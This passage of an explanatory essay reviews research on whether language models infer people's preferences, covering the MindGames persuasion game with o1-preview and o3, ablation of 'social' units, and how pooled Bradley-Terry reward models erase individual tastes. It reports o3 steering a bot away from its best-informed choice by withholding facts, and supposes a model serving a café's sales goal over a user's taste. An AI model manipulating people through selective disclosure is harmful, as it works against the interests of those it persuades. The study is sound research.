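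Suppose the player wants proposal A and the bot initially favours C. The researchers arranged the effects so that two particular facts would persuade the bot to choose A, but it would choose B if it knew everything. The player therefore can't win by telling it everything, or by talking only about A.

The player can see what the bot knows and values in one condition, but has to ask in the other. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* compares 124 people with several models, especially OpenAI's o1-preview. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, tests a newer model, o3, on the same game. The table shows how often each persuaded the bot.

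| Player | Bot's knowledge and values hidden | Bot's knowledge and values shown |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 10–18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The range for o1-preview reflects a slight inconsistency in the 2025 results. The model did 11 points worse than people when the bot's values were hidden, which implies that it won 18 per cent of games, but it gained 68 points when the researchers showed it those values, which implies 10 per cent. A player who revealed six facts at random would win about 7.5 per cent of games.

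Both models were much better than people at using the bot's values once they had them, but worse at finding them out. In the 2025 study, the models' questions covered all of the bot's knowledge and values in at most 23 per cent of games, compared with about 40 per cent for people. o1-preview typically revealed two or three facts in its opening message, while people revealed one or none.

o1-preview's failure to ask about preferences seems to have been partly habit. When the researchers made it choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80 per cent of games, though they tried this in only 20. A general hint that it might want to ask about preferences didn't reliably help. So o1-preview could use a desire it had discovered, but it didn't reliably try to discover one unless it was made to consider asking.

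People also scored low, and they did no better when they could see the bot's values. Moore and colleagues suspect that many players hadn't fully understood the instructions. Some players never won and others won every time. The game requires players to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, so it tests memory and planning as well as understanding of other minds.

The 2026 study also replaced the bot with people who played its part. Human persuaders won about a third of these games whether or not they could see their partner's values. o3 did better, and the difference was significant when it could see the values, though there were only 35 such games. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without working out what they know and want, for instance by using rhetoric. Real people may also have told o3 what they wanted without being asked. Either way, a model's success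 at influencing people is poor evidence that it understands their preferences.

Newer models may be better at taking other minds into account when they plan. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks in which the model had to make a character believe something by moving objects and directing people. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent and was the only model to outperform humans. But those tasks are about beliefs, and a model could plan around what someone believes without having to discover what they like.

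### Does the method matter?

Researchers who agree about these scores can still disagree about whether a model has a theory of mind. Hu and colleagues think this is largely because some researchers require only that a model give the same answers as people, while others require that it use the same computation to reach them. A still stricter view is that the computation must use a theory of how mental states cause actions, which the model can run backwards to infer mental states from actions.

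Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that stores the answers to a huge number of multiplication problems and looks them up when asked. An engineer could add each answer it lacked, and its score would keep rising even though it never learned to multiply. They worry that something similar happens to models that companies run on their own servers. After a researcher publishes questions that a model gets wrong, the company may train on them, so that the next version gets them right. They recommend testing models that anyone can download, because those stay the same.

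Hu and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to test for a general method, because nobody can list all the situations in which people use theory of mind. Someone who only wants the right lunch may not care how the system chose it, and a lookup table would serve Ayaka perfectly well if it covered every meal she would ever eat.

Psychologists don't agree on how people judge what is in someone else's mind. People may apply a theory, imagine what they would do themselves, or go straight from what they see to a judgement. They also make some of the mistakes that researchers hold against models. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did worse on altered stories like the one about the transparent popcorn bag.

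Muchovej and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking whether a model's answers fit together, regardless of how it produced them. That standard seems more useful for preferences. When a model correctly answers that Ayaka likes broccoli, the answer is of little use to her unless the model also predicts her choices in restaurants it has never read about. If it does, it matters little whether it reasons about her as a friend would.

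### Switching parts off

Another way to study the method is to look inside the model. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) borrowed a technique that neuroscientists use to find which parts of the brain respond to stories about other people's minds. They gave 20 open models stories that involve mental states and similar control stories that don't, such as one in which a printed bus timetable is out of date. They found the units (the individual numbers that pass from layer to layer) whose values differed most between the two kinds of story. Then they set those units, never more than 1 per cent of the total, to zero and tested the models again.

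When the researchers switched off the units that had responded to the difference, the models did worse on theory-of-mind questions on average, and the drop was larger than when they switched off the same number of units that hadn't responded to it. The models also did worse on questions about what speakers mean beyond their literal words, but showed no clear drop on tests of grammar and simple inference between sentences. This suggests that some of what a model uses for questions about minds is at least partly separate from its general command of language.

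These units may not be specific to reasoning about minds, though. Switching them off also made models worse at tracking objects, such as which box holds what after several moves. Many theory-of-mind questions involve moved objects, so the units may mostly help a model keep track of things in a story.

The experiment shows even less about desires. In one desire story, a coach tells his team that they will practise outside unless lightning forces them into the gym, and the model has to say where he wanted to practise. A model can nearly answer this by repeating what the coach said. The researchers also looked for units that responded to such stories together with false-belief stories, so the results can't show whether a model handles desires separately from beliefs.

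A more direct experiment would look for the units in the model that change when Ayaka's taste changes, and alter them. If the model then predicted that she would order the cookie, walk further for one and be disappointed when the cookies ran out, it would probably be using a single representation of her taste for all three predictions. If only its answer to "What does Ayaka like?" changed, it would have a stored answer rather than a model of her preferences.

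### One score for everybody

These questions about what a model understands are separate from how developers train it to please people. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second system, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Many reward models use a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each answer *a* gets a score *r*(*a*), and the probability that someone prefers *a* to *b* is

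P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(–(*r*(*a*) – *r*(*b*))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of about 2.2 raises the probability to 90 per cent for the higher-scoring answer. The formula doesn't account for who is choosing, so if developers pool everyone's comparisons, each answer gets a single score for everybody.

Suppose a chatbot can suggest crackers or broccoli to people who ask for a snack. Of the people who compare the two answers, 60 per cent prefer crackers and 40 per cent prefer broccoli. Each person makes the same number of comparisons and picks their favourite nine times out of ten.

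| | Share of people | Chance of choosing crackers | Lead of crackers over broccoli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracker lovers | 60% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Broccoli lovers | 40% | 10% | –2.2 |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | 58% | 0.3 |

The pooled figure is 0.6 × 90 plus 0.4 × 10, or 58 per cent. A reward model that fits the data perfectly will give crackers a lead of 0.3, which represents a slight preference that nobody in the example has. If the groups were equal in size, the lead would be zero and the model would treat everybody as indifferent. A million more comparisons would only make the 58 per cent estimate more precise.

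A chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would suggest crackers to everyone. Its suggestion would match the snack people would have picked for themselves 58 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if each group got its own favourite. A less strictly trained chatbot would sometimes suggest broccoli, but not specifically to the people who like it.

Unlike the formula used earlier for Lena, the pooled reward model has no term for a person's own taste, so its scores represent generic desirability, whatever the chatbot understands about people. People who supply more comparisons count for more, so the scores don't quite represent the majority's taste. If the broccoli lovers supplied 60 per cent of the comparisons, broccoli would win even though most people prefer crackers.

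Reward models usually take the user's request into account as well as the answer. If the request says "I can't stand crackers", the model can learn to score broccoli higher. To account for preferences the user hasn't written, developers would have to give the reward model other information about the person, such as their earlier choices, or train separate scores for people with different tastes.

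### Naming a desire and respecting it

Passing a desire task doesn't supply that missing information. Developers could build a reward model from a language model that always gives Ayaka the right food. But if two people send the same request and say nothing about themselves, the reward model can't use its ability to reason about tastes. It receives the same text both times, so it has to give any particular answer the same score for both people.

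Even when a user states a preference, the comparisons determine how the system learns to respond to it. If someone asks for a supper recipe and mentions that they love cold lard, the people comparing answers may consistently choose the one that suggests a salad. The reward model would then learn to score salad higher, and the chatbot could recommend salad even though it can correctly say that the user wants lard. The chatbot's score on a desire task wouldn't help anyone predict that recommendation.

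MindGames distinguishes understanding a preference from respecting it even more clearly. In the published example from the 2026 study, the player wins by telling the bot that proposal A speeds up development, which the bot likes, and that C makes AI less safe. The player must not mention that B would increase both development speed and public trust, because the bot likes both and would choose B. o3 won 65 per cent of games when it could see the bot's values, which it used to steer the bot away from the proposal the bot would have chosen with all the facts. This shows that a system can use an accurate account of what somebody wants against them. It isn't evidence that o3 would do the same to a user of its own accord, because the researchers had told it to win.

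A system can also satisfy people's preferences without representing them. A lift takes passengers to the floor whose button they press, but it can't help someone who has pressed the wrong one.

A researcher could test whether a model respects Ayaka's preference by giving it the same information about her in three separate runs. In the first, the researcher would ask what she wants for lunch. In the second, the researcher would ask the model to order her lunch, and in the third, repeat that request but add that the café is trying to sell more cookies. A model that names cookies in the first run may have failed to infer her preference. If it names broccoli in the first run, orders broccoli in the second, and orders cookies only in the third, it inferred her preference correctly but gave the café's goal more weight.
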